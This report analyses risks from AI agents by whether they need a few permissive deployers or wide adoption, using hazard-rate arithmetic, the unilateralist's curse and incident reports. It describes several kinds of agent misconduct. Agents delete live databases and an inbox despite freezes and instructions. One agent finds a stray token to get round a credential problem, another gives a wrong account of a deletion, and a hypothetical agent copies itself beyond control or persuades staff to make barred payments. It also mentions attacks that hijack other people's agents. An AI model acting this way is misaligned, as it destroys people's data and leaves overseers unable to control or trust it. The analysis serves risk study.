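# Which risks from AI agents need only a few permissive deployers, and which need wide adoption

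## What are the risks of AI agents, and who has to deploy them for each to arise?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. It runs code, sends messages, edits files or makes payments, where a chatbot without tools only produces text for a person to read. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, adopts nearly this definition after noting that researchers have not agreed on one. Most current agents consist of a large language model connected to outside software. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available tools that developers had written for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. About two thirds of them served software development. Over those sixteen months the tools that change something, as opposed to reading or analysing it, rose from 27% to 65%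 of use. (Stein estimates use from downloads, and a downloaded tool may sit idle.)

Agency comes in degrees. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, breaks it into four components: how hard a goal the system can achieve, how complex an environment it can work in, how well it adapts to surprises, and how much it can do without human supervision.

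### Deployers and how they differ

Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer who trains an agent's underlying model, the "system deployer" who builds a product around it and connects it to tools, and the user who gives it a goal. One company can hold several of these roles. To make counting simpler, this report treats them as one and uses "deployer" for whoever sets an agent running and decides what it may access. That can be a person with a laptop, a firm, a government, or an AI developer testing its own model before release.

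Deployers differ in the access they grant, and an agent that can only read a database cannot delete it. They also differ in how many of the agent's actions they ask to approve. This depends more on configuration than on technology: as Stein points out, a coding agent such as Claude Code has a mode that skips its permission checks. Finally, deployers differ in intent, and a few want to do harm.

Anthropic has measured some of the variation in how much freedom people give agents. New users of Claude Code let it work without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the difference. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45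 minutes. Among customers using Claude through its API, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible.

These figures cover one supplier, Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic cannot see every check that a customer has in place. Still, average use in the figures is cautious, with a long tail of less cautious use, and Anthropic warns that the average can obscure that tail. A *permissive deployer* is in the tail and gives agents much more access, or much less supervision, than most deployers do. The *typical firm* is in the middle of the distribution of agent use.

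### Six risks

An *accident* is harm that nobody intended, caused by an agent that does its task badly. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Stein cites more harmful, real accidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

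*Misuse* is harm that the person using the agent wants, as when a criminal runs one to scam strangers.

An *uncontrolled agent* acts outside its authorised limits, and its deployer does not notice or cannot promptly stop it. For example, an office assistant barred by its deployer from making payments might email the user's colleague in accounts and persuade her to pay, without the user seeing. Shavit and colleagues describe this way round a hard-coded restriction, and a more serious case in which an agent copies its own code to machines outside the deployer's control. The cheesecake buyer's assistant is not uncontrolled in this sense, because the buyer can see the ticket and switch the assistant off.

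*Correlated failure* means that many deployers fail at the same time because their agents share a model, a supplier or a flaw. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a lender that keeps a few staff to handle the 1% of cases where its loan-approval chatbot fails. A rare fault that disables every copy of the chatbot at once would halt its lending. Their example involves only one company, but if most lenders in a country used the same model for their chatbots, one bad update could stop lending nationwide.

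*Economic dependence* is a state in which withdrawing agents would stop essential work because people or other systems can no longer take over. If, some years later, those same lenders employ nobody who can assess a loan by hand, even a planned withdrawal of working agents would stop the lending.

*Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people these relied on. For example, a manager might start by taking software's advice on the staff rota and end up approving whatever it proposes. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tells a fictional story in which nearly every manager does this. Firms that insist on human workers can't compete on price, and the automated companies trade more and more with one another. By the time people conclude that these companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for basic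 needs and cannot shut them down. The story describes how disempowerment could happen but gives no evidence of how likely it is.

### How others sort AI risks

Most published classifications sort risks by cause or scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend, but notes that many real risks combine causes. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from earlier work, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it and whether the harm is intentional. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by the reach of a model and the size of its effects on society, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) adopts this definition. Under it, a systemic risk could start with one laboratory or with many firms.

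In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents covers only the last step before the harm. They add a third perspective, structure, which covers the incentives and surroundings that push people towards risky choices. Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors.

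They also distinguish the perspectives by whether a single actor could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. This is true of misuse and accidents, but under the structural perspective, changing one actor's behaviour leaves the risk about the same, much as removing one trigger does little to prevent an avalanche on a slope that is ready to slide.

Asking whether a risk is structural comes close to asking how many deployers it needs, but two of the paper's own examples show that the questions differ. AI that helped one state track another's nuclear forces could push either of them to strike first, and two governments are enough for that structural risk. The Uber crash also had structural causes, but it took only one company. Structure explains why a deployer takes a risk, not how many deployers have to take it.

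*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sorts catastrophes by the path that leads to them. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions, caused by many systems, that weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have weakened institutions for years when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.

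Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative paths recognizes that ordinary social harms could add up to an existential one, which the older picture of a sudden takeover misses. But it does not settle who has to deploy what. The decisive path begins with a single system, yet in Kasirzadeh's account the damage spreads quickly because infrastructure across the world is connected to that system, which sounds like wide adoption. A small group might carry out the attack that triggers the catastrophe on the accumulative path, even though that path involves many AI systems. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's contrast between nuclear weapons, which "a handful of powerful actors" control, and climate change, which adds up everyone's choices, but uses it to separate sudden risks from gradual ones.

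Two other classifications do consider the number of actors involved. Critch and Russell first ask whether a unified group is accountable for the technology. If none is, they call the problem diffusion of responsibility. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from a variety of companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. However, their question is mainly about who created the technology, so a model that one company makes and a million firms run would count as having a unified creator despite its million deployers.

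Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is the closest precedent for sorting risks by whether they need few or many actors, though it covers technology in general. In a "Type-1" vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who would want to devastate civilisation are likely to succeed. In a "Type-2b" vulnerability, a great many actors each do slight damage, and the total is devastating. For example, global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people able to drive cars did so. Bostrom sets a very high threshold for devastation, either the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Type-1 also excludes well-meaning but careless deployers, because it requires actors who want to cause devastation.

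### The claim to test

The claim is that accidents, misuse and uncontrolled agents are *few-deployer risks*, meaning that the first serious case can occur while most firms use no agents. Correlated failure, economic dependence and gradual disempowerment would be *many-deployer risks*, which arise only once agents do a large share of the work in an economy or a sector.

| Risk | What must be in place for a first serious case, on this claim | Deployers needed |
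|---|---|---|
| Accident | An agent that can damage something valuable without approval | Few |
| Misuse | A capable agent and a person who wants to do harm with it | Few |
| Uncontrolled agent | An agent able to get past its limits, and a deployer whose monitoring or shutdown fails | Few |
| Correlated failure | Most of a sector relying on one model or supplier, or sharing one flaw | Many |
| Economic dependence | Agents doing essential work that people can no longer take over | Many |
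| Gradual disempowerment | Agents replacing people across firms and public institutions | Many |

Stein cites real cases of misuse and costly mistakes up to early 2026, and describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far. This fits the claim that structural risks need many deployers, but supports it only weakly, because the record would look the same if those risks were improbable at any level of adoption.

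Some of Stein's misuse cases don't fit neatly into either category. Criminals have manipulated other people's agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency. One criminal can start such an attack, but it requires victims who run agents, and the more people run them, the more there is to steal. This is a *mixed risk*, which a few deployers can start but whose size depends on how many others use agents. The flash crash is also hard to classify, because heavy automation in one market was enough for it to happen, regardless of how automated the rest of the economy was.

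If the claim holds even roughly, it changes how to interpret the *adoption rate*, the share of firms that report using AI or agents. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a million firms, 2% of them use agents, and one in a hundred of those users is permissive. A survey would correctly show that 98% of firms use no agents, which is good reason to think the economy does not yet depend on them. But it is little reassurance about accidents, because 200 permissive firms already use agents, and a survey of firms would not count a lone fraudster. A high adoption rate can also mislead, because firms that use agents only to tidy meeting notes could easily stop. How much an economy relies on agents depends on *depth of use*, meaning how much of the work agents do and how hard that work would be without them.

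### The first event, the number of events and the worst event

The question "When will this risk arrive?" can mean when the first serious case will happen, how many cases there will be, or how bad the worst one will be. Adoption affects each of these differently.

Stay with the 200 permissive firms, and suppose that each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious accident in a year, independently of the others. The *hazard rate*, the expected number of events per unit of time, is then 200 × 0.01 = 2 accidents a year. The chance of at least one within the year is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. Let adoption grow tenfold, with the same share of permissive firms. The expected number rises tenfold, to 20 a year, but the chance of at least one can only climb from 86% to nearly 100%. Most of what adoption could do to the date of the first accident, it had done while 98% of firms were still without agents.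 (Independence is the assumption that correlated failure breaks.)

That arithmetic leaves out how large an accident could be. Bostrom illustrates this with two imaginary technologies, each of which takes five semi-skilled people a year of work. One produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and most cities would probably survive if that technology existed. The other produces a pathogen that can kill billions from one release. Their equal difficulty suggests a similar number of attempts, but the pathogen's worst outcome is far worse.

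The size of the worst event AI agents could cause depends partly on what a single deployer lets them access, regardless of how widely agents are adopted. It can also depend on how many others run the same model because, as Stein notes, a flaw in a widely used model carries over to every agent built on it. A flaw that first leads an agent to delete one firm's database could, at higher adoption, lead agents to delete databases at thousands of firms in the same week.

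## How can one tell whether a risk depends on a few deployers or on many?

The calculation with 200 permissive firms left out the careful firms, which also have accidents. Each careful firm is much less likely to have one, but there are many more careful firms. To tell which group a risk depends on, one has to compare how much each group contributes to the total risk.

### Adding up the chances of a first accident

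Number the deployers from 1 to n. Let p₁ be the probability that deployer 1 causes a serious accident within a year, p₂ the same probability for deployer 2, and so on. If accidents at different deployers are independent, the probability that a year passes without any is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a small p, 1 − p is almost the same as e⁻ᵖ, so this product is almost the same as e^(−λ), where

λ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

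The sum λ is the hazard rate. If it stays constant, the probability of no accident in t years is e^(−λt), and the expected wait for the first accident is 1/λ years.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same reasoning to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people can end it. In his model, E people or groups each have the same yearly probability P of ending it, so the hazard rate is E × P. The mean wait is then less than 1/(EP), and the median is about 0.7/(EP). Sotos counts only those who could both obtain the weapon and deliver it. For nuclear weapons, he puts that number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Similarly, a deployer adds to the sum above only if its agents can reach something worth damaging.

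Sotos gives everyone the same probability but mentions that one could divide people into subgroups with different probabilities and add up their risks. For AI agents, the differences between subgroups can determine whether a risk depends on a few deployers or on many. Suppose, for illustration, that a million deployers use agents. 999,000 are cautious, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The other 1,000 are permissive, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. On average, the cautious group causes about 0.1 accidents a year and the permissive group causes 1. The total is about 1.1 a year, so the expected wait for an accident is about 11 months. The chance of an accident reaches 5% after 17 days and 50% in under eight months.

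The risk depends almost entirely on the permissive group, which is one deployer in a thousand. If that group stopped using agents, the expected wait would rise from 11 months to ten years. If the cautious group doubled instead, the wait would only fall to 10 months.

The cautious majority causes most of the accidents if each permissive deployer instead has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident and the cautious deployers' risk stays the same. Each permissive deployer is still a hundred times as risky as a cautious one, but together the permissive deployers now cause an average of 0.01 accidents a year, a tenth of what the cautious group causes.

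| Change | Expected wait if permissive deployers are 10,000 times as risky | Expected wait if they are 100 times as risky |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 9.1 years |
| Permissive group stops | 10 years | 10 years |
| Cautious group doubles | 10 months | 4.8 years |
| Only a tenth of the cautious group ever adopts | 12 months | 50 years |

Permissive deployers contribute more than half of the hazard rate when the ratio of their individual risk to that of cautious deployers is greater than the ratio of cautious to permissive deployers. In this example there are 999 cautious deployers for every permissive one, so the permissive group contributes more than half if each member is 10,000 times as risky as a cautious deployer, but not if each is only 100 times as risky.

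Epidemiologists know this pattern well. The risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, but in most populations younger mothers have most of the babies with the condition because they have most of the babies overall. Rose's *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* distinguishes a "high-risk" approach to prevention, which protects the most susceptible people, from a population approach, which tries to control whatever determines how common the disease is. Restricting permissive deployers is a high-risk approach. It works well for the risks in the middle column of the table and badly for those in the right-hand column.

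Nobody has measured how much the probability of an accident differs between deployers. A factor close to 10,000 is conceivable because the effects of safeguards can multiply. If a cautious deployer has three independent checks, and each stops 95% of dangerous actions, only one dangerous action in 8,000 gets past all three. A deployer with no checks would then be 8,000 times as likely to have an accident. The real factor would be smaller because checks aren't fully independent in practice. For instance, the same tired employee might approve an action and later review the log.

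This uncertainty affects the estimated wait. If the two versions of the example seem equally likely, the expected wait is about five years, the average of 11 months and 9.1 years. Averaging the two hazard rates and taking the reciprocal gives 20 months, which is much too short.

The constant rate is also a simplification, because the number of deployers is growing. In Sotos's model, the median wait before someone ends civilisation falls from 600 years to about 190 if the number of people able to do so grows by 1% a year. The assumption that deployers are independent also fails when they use the same AI model.

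### Harms that begin past a threshold

Adding up yearly probabilities doesn't work for a harm such as economic dependence. No single firm has a one-in-a-million chance each year of making the economy dependent on agents. What matters is the share of all work that agents do:

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here w₁ is the share of the economy's work that firm 1 does, and a₁ is the fraction of that work it has handed over to agents. Suppose the harm begins once S passes 30%, because beyond that point too few people remain who could step in if the agents stopped. (A real threshold would probably be less sharp, and it would depend on which work agents do as well as how much.)

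In a hypothetical economy of a million equal-sized firms, 1,000 are permissive and let agents do all their work. If no other firm uses agents, S is 0.1%, far below the threshold. If all the others hand over 40% of their work to agents, S is just over 40%. If the 1,000 permissive firms then gave up agents entirely, S would fall to just under 40%, still well above the threshold.

S and the hazard rate are both sums, but extreme firms have far less influence on S. One deployer can be thousands of times as likely as another to cause an accident, but no firm can give agents more than all of its work. If the typical firm hands over 40%, a firm of the same size that hands over everything adds only two and a half times as much to S.

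Whether a threshold harm needs many deployers depends on how concentrated the work is, so it has to be judged sector by sector. If three companies handle nearly all of a country's card payments, those three could make its shops dependent on agents even if most firms use none.

If adoption stopped growing today, a first accident would still happen eventually as long as the hazard rate stayed above zero. But a harm that requires adoption to pass a threshold would never happen if adoption stopped below it, unless the threshold itself fell, for example because the people who used to do the work retired or forgot how.

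### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The economist Hal Varian distinguished three ways a system's reliability can depend on the people who share the work of protecting it. In the *total-effort* case, it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. In the *weakest-link* case, it depends on whoever does the least, as when villagers each maintain a stretch of the same dyke and the sea comes in at the lowest point. In the *best-shot* case, it depends on whoever does the most.

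AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, describes Scott Barrett's similar way of classifying problems that countries share. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries, eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, and one country could deflect an asteroid for everyone.

Economic dependence and gradual disempowerment resemble the total-effort case because they depend on how much work the whole economy hands over to AI. Technical fixes can be best shots, because a supplier that repairs a flaw in its model protects everyone who uses the repaired version. AI Impacts puts the technical problem of making superintelligent AI safe in this category, as long as countries are not racing to build it.

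The risk of accidents depends on the total risk from all the permissive deployers, so it is misleading to treat accidents as a weakest-link problem, in which the single most permissive deployer determines the risk. In the first version of the example, stopping one permissive deployer lengthens the expected wait for an accident by about seven hours, because 999 others are just as risky. Stopping all 1,000 lengthens it by nine years.

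A true weakest link exists when one deployer adds far more risk than the rest. If the example also includes an AI developer whose own experiments would cause five serious accidents a year on average, the hazard rate rises to 6.1 and the expected wait falls to two months. Stopping that developer would bring the wait back to 11 months, while stopping all 1,000 permissive deployers instead would add less than two weeks. Sotos describes the limiting case, in which someone acquires a civilisation-ending technology in order to use it. Once one such person exists, the number of other people with the technology makes no difference.

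Barrett's scheme also has a category that Varian's three cases lack, *mutual restraint*, which covers goods that countries provide by not doing something, such as not using nuclear weapons. Few-deployer risks have much in common with this category, because avoiding the first serious case requires every deployer able to cause one to hold back.

### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of actors who can each take some step that affects everybody. All of them want to take it only if it would do good overall, but none of them knows its true value. Each forms an estimate, with an independent random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful and each actor has a probability p of wrongly thinking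 it beneficial, the probability that at least one of the N actors goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor makes the wrong decision about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with 20 it is about 97%. The group goes wrong because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish and the individual estimates are unbiased.

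Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The formula is the same as for the chance of at least one accident, except that p is now the probability of an error of judgement. This helps explain why some deployers are permissive. If thousands of firms consider whether an agent is safe to run unsupervised, some will wrongly conclude that it is, even if all of them think carefully. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs introductory courses, applies the idea to AI catastrophes. It thinks the decisions of a minority might be enough to cause one, perhaps even those of a single actor with good intentions.

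Unlike the actors in the model, real deployers have an extra incentive to go ahead, because they keep the profits from their agents while other people bear part of the harm. An agent is also more dangerous with a careless deployer than with a careful one, whereas the model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it.

The main reply is that rational actors who expect the unilateralist's curse will hold back. An actor's decision only makes a difference if nobody else goes ahead. In that case everyone else has presumably judged the step harmful, which is a strong reason to distrust one's own favourable estimate. Bostrom and colleagues make this point themselves, and calculate that if the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two actors should go ahead only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1.

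*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if everyone always held back, actors could learn nothing about each other's views from that restraint, and each would again have reason to trust their own judgement. In the equilibrium the post derives, actors with a favourable impression go ahead only some of the time. With 15 actors whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and with mistakes in either direction equally bad, each actor with a favourable impression goes ahead about 15% of the time.

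With these numbers, the post's formulas imply that if the 15 actors followed their impressions, somebody would take a harmful step 99% of the time. In the equilibrium, where actors hold back, this falls to about 43%, but their restraint also creates an 18% chance that nobody takes a step that would have been beneficial. A majority vote among the same 15 actors would work much better than individual restraint, giving the wrong answer less than 2% of the time.

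Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, examines whether such restraint is stable. He proves that if identical actors who can't communicate adopt the best strategy they could all follow, none can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. But if the strategy is to act with some probability between zero and one, a single actor can change its own probability without making the outcome worse, so it has no strong reason to stick to the strategy.

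*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers, and economic games with members of the public. People often went ahead when their evidence only slightly favoured doing so, even though others might have known more. They disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes made them hold back, but overall they still acted too often. This dislike reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

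The LessWrong post cites a more encouraging study, which found that firms bidding in US federal auctions allowed for the corresponding error, in which the winner is the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. But a firm that overbids bears the loss itself, while a deployer may not bear the loss when its agent harms strangers. The experiments by Lewis and colleagues are closer to the deployer's situation. They suggest that a handful of AI developers who know they are handling something dangerous might restrain themselves better than thousands of ordinary firms that each see their own decision as unimportant.

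In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) doubt that people can do the necessary calculations and prefer simple norms, such as deferring to the law or to an imagined majority vote. As a precedent, they mention a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused. They admit that such norms have a drawback, since Galileo would have had to keep quiet.

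Rational restraint and norms do not affect people who want to do harm or deployers who never consider that their choice might affect others. If every cautious deployer in the first version of the worked example became perfectly safe, the expected wait for an accident would rise from 11 months to 12, so restraint makes a large difference only if it reaches the permissive group.

### A two-part test

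These calculations suggest a pair of questions to ask about any risk from agents:

1. Would the risk remain if the most permissive 1% of deployers stopped using agents?
2. Would the risk remain if the typical firm never adopted them?

For accidents and other events that one deployer can cause, a risk "remains" if the expected time until one happens stays roughly the same. For harms with a threshold, a risk remains if agents still do enough of the work to pass it. People who use agents to do harm count as part of the 1%, whatever their settings.

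A few-deployer risk would mostly disappear without the extreme users but remain without the typical firms. The opposite is true of a many-deployer risk. A risk that would disappear in both cases needs a permissive or malicious deployer as well as many ordinary ones, as theft through other people's agents does. A risk that would remain in both cases needs neither group, because the deployers in between, such as fairly careful early adopters, are numerous enough to cause it by themselves.

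In the worked example, the most permissive 1% are 10,000 deployers, made up of the 1,000 permissive ones and 9,000 cautious ones. If they stop using agents, the wait for a first accident rises from 11 months to ten years in the first version, but only from nine years to ten in the second. If instead adoption is low among typical firms, so that only a tenth of the cautious group ever use agents, the wait is 12 months in the first version and 50 years in the second. So in the second version accidents behave like a many-deployer risk, even though a single firm causes each one. A first accident can happen in that version while most firms use no agents, but probably not soon.

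| Risk | Would it remain if the most permissive 1% stopped? | Would it remain if the typical firm never adopted? | Provisional classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Mostly not, if deployers' probabilities are very unequal; otherwise yes | Yes | Few-deployer |
| Misuse | Mostly not, if that 1% includes nearly everyone who wants to do harm | Yes, except for attacks on other people's agents | Few-deployer, in part mixed |
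| Uncontrolled agent | Probably not, if it takes unusually wide access or weak monitoring | Yes, though how far it spreads may depend on others | Few-deployer |
| Correlated failure | Yes, because cautious deployers share models too | No, unless a few firms dominate the sector | Many-deployer |
| Economic dependence | Yes | No, unless a few firms do the essential work | Many-deployer |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Probably not | Many-deployer |

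The least certain entry is the first one for accidents. With a cut-off of 1%, permissive deployers contribute most of the hazard only if they are on average more than 99 times as risky as everyone else. That is plausible for accidents that three or four safeguards would each have been likely to prevent, but less so for accidents caused by model mistakes that no ordinary check would catch.

The "yes" answers in the second question's column are also based on the assumption that equally capable agents would exist even if typical firms never bought any. Without those sales, AI developers would earn less and might build less capable agents, so the permissive deployers might have nothing very dangerous to run.

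Accident records could help answer the first question by showing whether the deployers who had accidents gave their agents more access than others did. They would be less useful for correlated failure. Rose points out that if everybody in a population has the same exposure to the cause of a disease, comparing the sick with the healthy can identify only what makes some people more susceptible, not the cause itself. Similarly, if every bank uses the same model, comparing the banks whose agents failed with those whose agents didn't might show that the first group had weaker checks, but not that the model was at fault.

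## Do the first serious accidents come from the most permissive deployers?

We can't blame an accident on permissive deployers without knowing what deployers normally allow. Suppose an agent deletes a company's database while nobody at the company is supervising it. If most other deployers supervise their agents just as little and have only been luckier, the accident came from ordinary use.

### How much agent use varies

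The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. For customers who build their own agents on Claude, it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) and could only look at each one in isolation.

In Claude Code, the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds in the months before the study, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, about 60 times the median. Typical use can therefore look stable while the most extreme use becomes more permissive. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users had doubled by mid-February, or because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

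A long turn isn't necessarily dangerous, and experienced users' higher interruption rate suggests that people who approve everything automatically may still be watching. But supervision does seem to decrease as tasks get harder. A human was involved in some way in 87% of the sampled tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The 0.8% of actions that looked irreversible amount to about 8,000 in this sample alone.

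The study probably misses some of the most permissive use. Anthropic's software leaves out any kind of task that only a few customers perform, and the strangest deployments probably involve such tasks. When Claude classified the tool calls, it sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved. It also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and Anthropic expects that many of the actions that looked riskiest were security tests.

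Anthropic has since examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, partly to learn whether people without coding experience can direct an agent. Its August product announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is more informative about supervision. It reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking before it runs shell commands.

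These figures suggest that unsupervised use is too common to call extreme. If a quarter of sessions skip the checks, and each is more than three times as risky as a session that keeps them, those sessions will cause more than half of all accidents. That seems quite possible. But stopping the most permissive 1% of users would leave nearly all of those sessions running. The people running them might include a much smaller and more dangerous group, whose unsupervised agents can also damage something valuable. Neither publication measures the size of this group.

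### Replit, PocketOS and Meta

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a database containing data on hundreds of executives and companies while Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was experimenting with the tool (TechTarget, *3 enterprise AI horror stories for CISOs from 2025*). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent could evidently still make them. SaaStr later recovered the data. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that the same things would have happened even if he had known what he had since learned about AI, but that he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion, which turned out to be wrong.

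An agent that can delete live data during an experiment has more access than it needs, and TechTarget advises companies to keep development and live systems strictly separate. It is less clear whether Lemkin gave his agent more access than other Replit customers did. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing new safeguards for the product, which suggests that other customers had faced the same risk.

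The second case did more harm to outsiders. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task the agent had a problem with its credentials, looked for others and found a token, a string of characters that works like a password. It used the token to delete the company's live database and backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. Rental companies could no longer see their recent reservations. Crane, who founded PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of these customers cannot operate without it.

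Nobody at PocketOS had decided to give the agent such wide access. The Daily WTF quotes Crane as saying that the company created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. Railway, which hosted the database, largely confirms this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The easiest route produced a token with more power than the work required. Railway's dashboard also gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which software uses, deleted the data immediately.

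PocketOS can fairly be blamed for leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it. But any Railway customer who got a token the same easy way and kept it on a machine with an agent faced a similar risk. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware.

The third case, at Meta in March 2026, fits the claim about permissive deployers least well. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted a wrong answer without the engineer's permission. Someone acted on the answer, which exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that the exposure lasted about two hours and that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

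Meta replied that no user data was mishandled, that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that further checks would have prevented the problem. It also said that the agent had only answered a question. If so, the agent needed very little access to cause a serious incident, because a person with far more access carried out its advice. Restricting the agent's tools would have helped only if the restrictions had stopped it from posting.

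A month earlier Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, said that her agent had deleted her entire inbox even though she had told it to check with her before acting. Yue almost certainly knew the risks. Her instruction, like Lemkin's freeze, worked only if the agent obeyed it.

### OpenClaw agents left open to the internet

Yue's agent ran on OpenClaw, a free assistant that people install on their own computers and connect to email, calendars and other services. It spread very quickly in early 2026. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as designed to ask for approval before each action, although many users choose "allow always". Some users also made the agent's control page accessible from the internet. Outsiders can count these exposed agents without waiting for anyone to report an accident, which makes OpenClaw useful evidence.

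Censys, a company that scans the internet, published the first primary count of exposed OpenClaw instances in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, based on a search for the titles of OpenClaw's control pages. The next count came from the security firm SecurityScorecard and is reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The security blog CyberDesserts later searched Censys data for signs of the software other than the page title, as described in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

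| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| Early February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard |
| February peak | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, as CyberDesserts reports it |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, from Censys data |
| Late March | About 500,000 | "Public reporting" that Li and colleagues cite |

The counts come from different methods, which could explain part of the rise and fall. The last figure is about eight times what CyberDesserts found at the end of the same month, and there is little reason to rely on it without the original scan.

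An exposed agent isn't necessarily open to everyone, and Censys found that most of the control pages still required a token. In an early count of 40,214 instances, SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812, or about 32%, as vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* later put the share at 35.4%, although press reports of the first scan had called 63% of deployments exploitable. The firm also linked 549 instances, or 1.4%, to earlier breaches, but this does not show that OpenClaw caused them, so the scans are good evidence of risky settings but very weak evidence of accidents.

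It is also unclear whether the exposed users chose those settings. Censys states that OpenClaw accepts connections only from the user's own machine by default, which would mean that exposed users had departed from the recommended set-up. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports SecurityScorecard's finding that the control page accepts connections from any network "out of the box". If SecurityScorecard is right, many of these people were typical OpenClaw users who never changed a setting. The share of users who left their agents open is also unknown, because nobody knows how many instances were not exposed.

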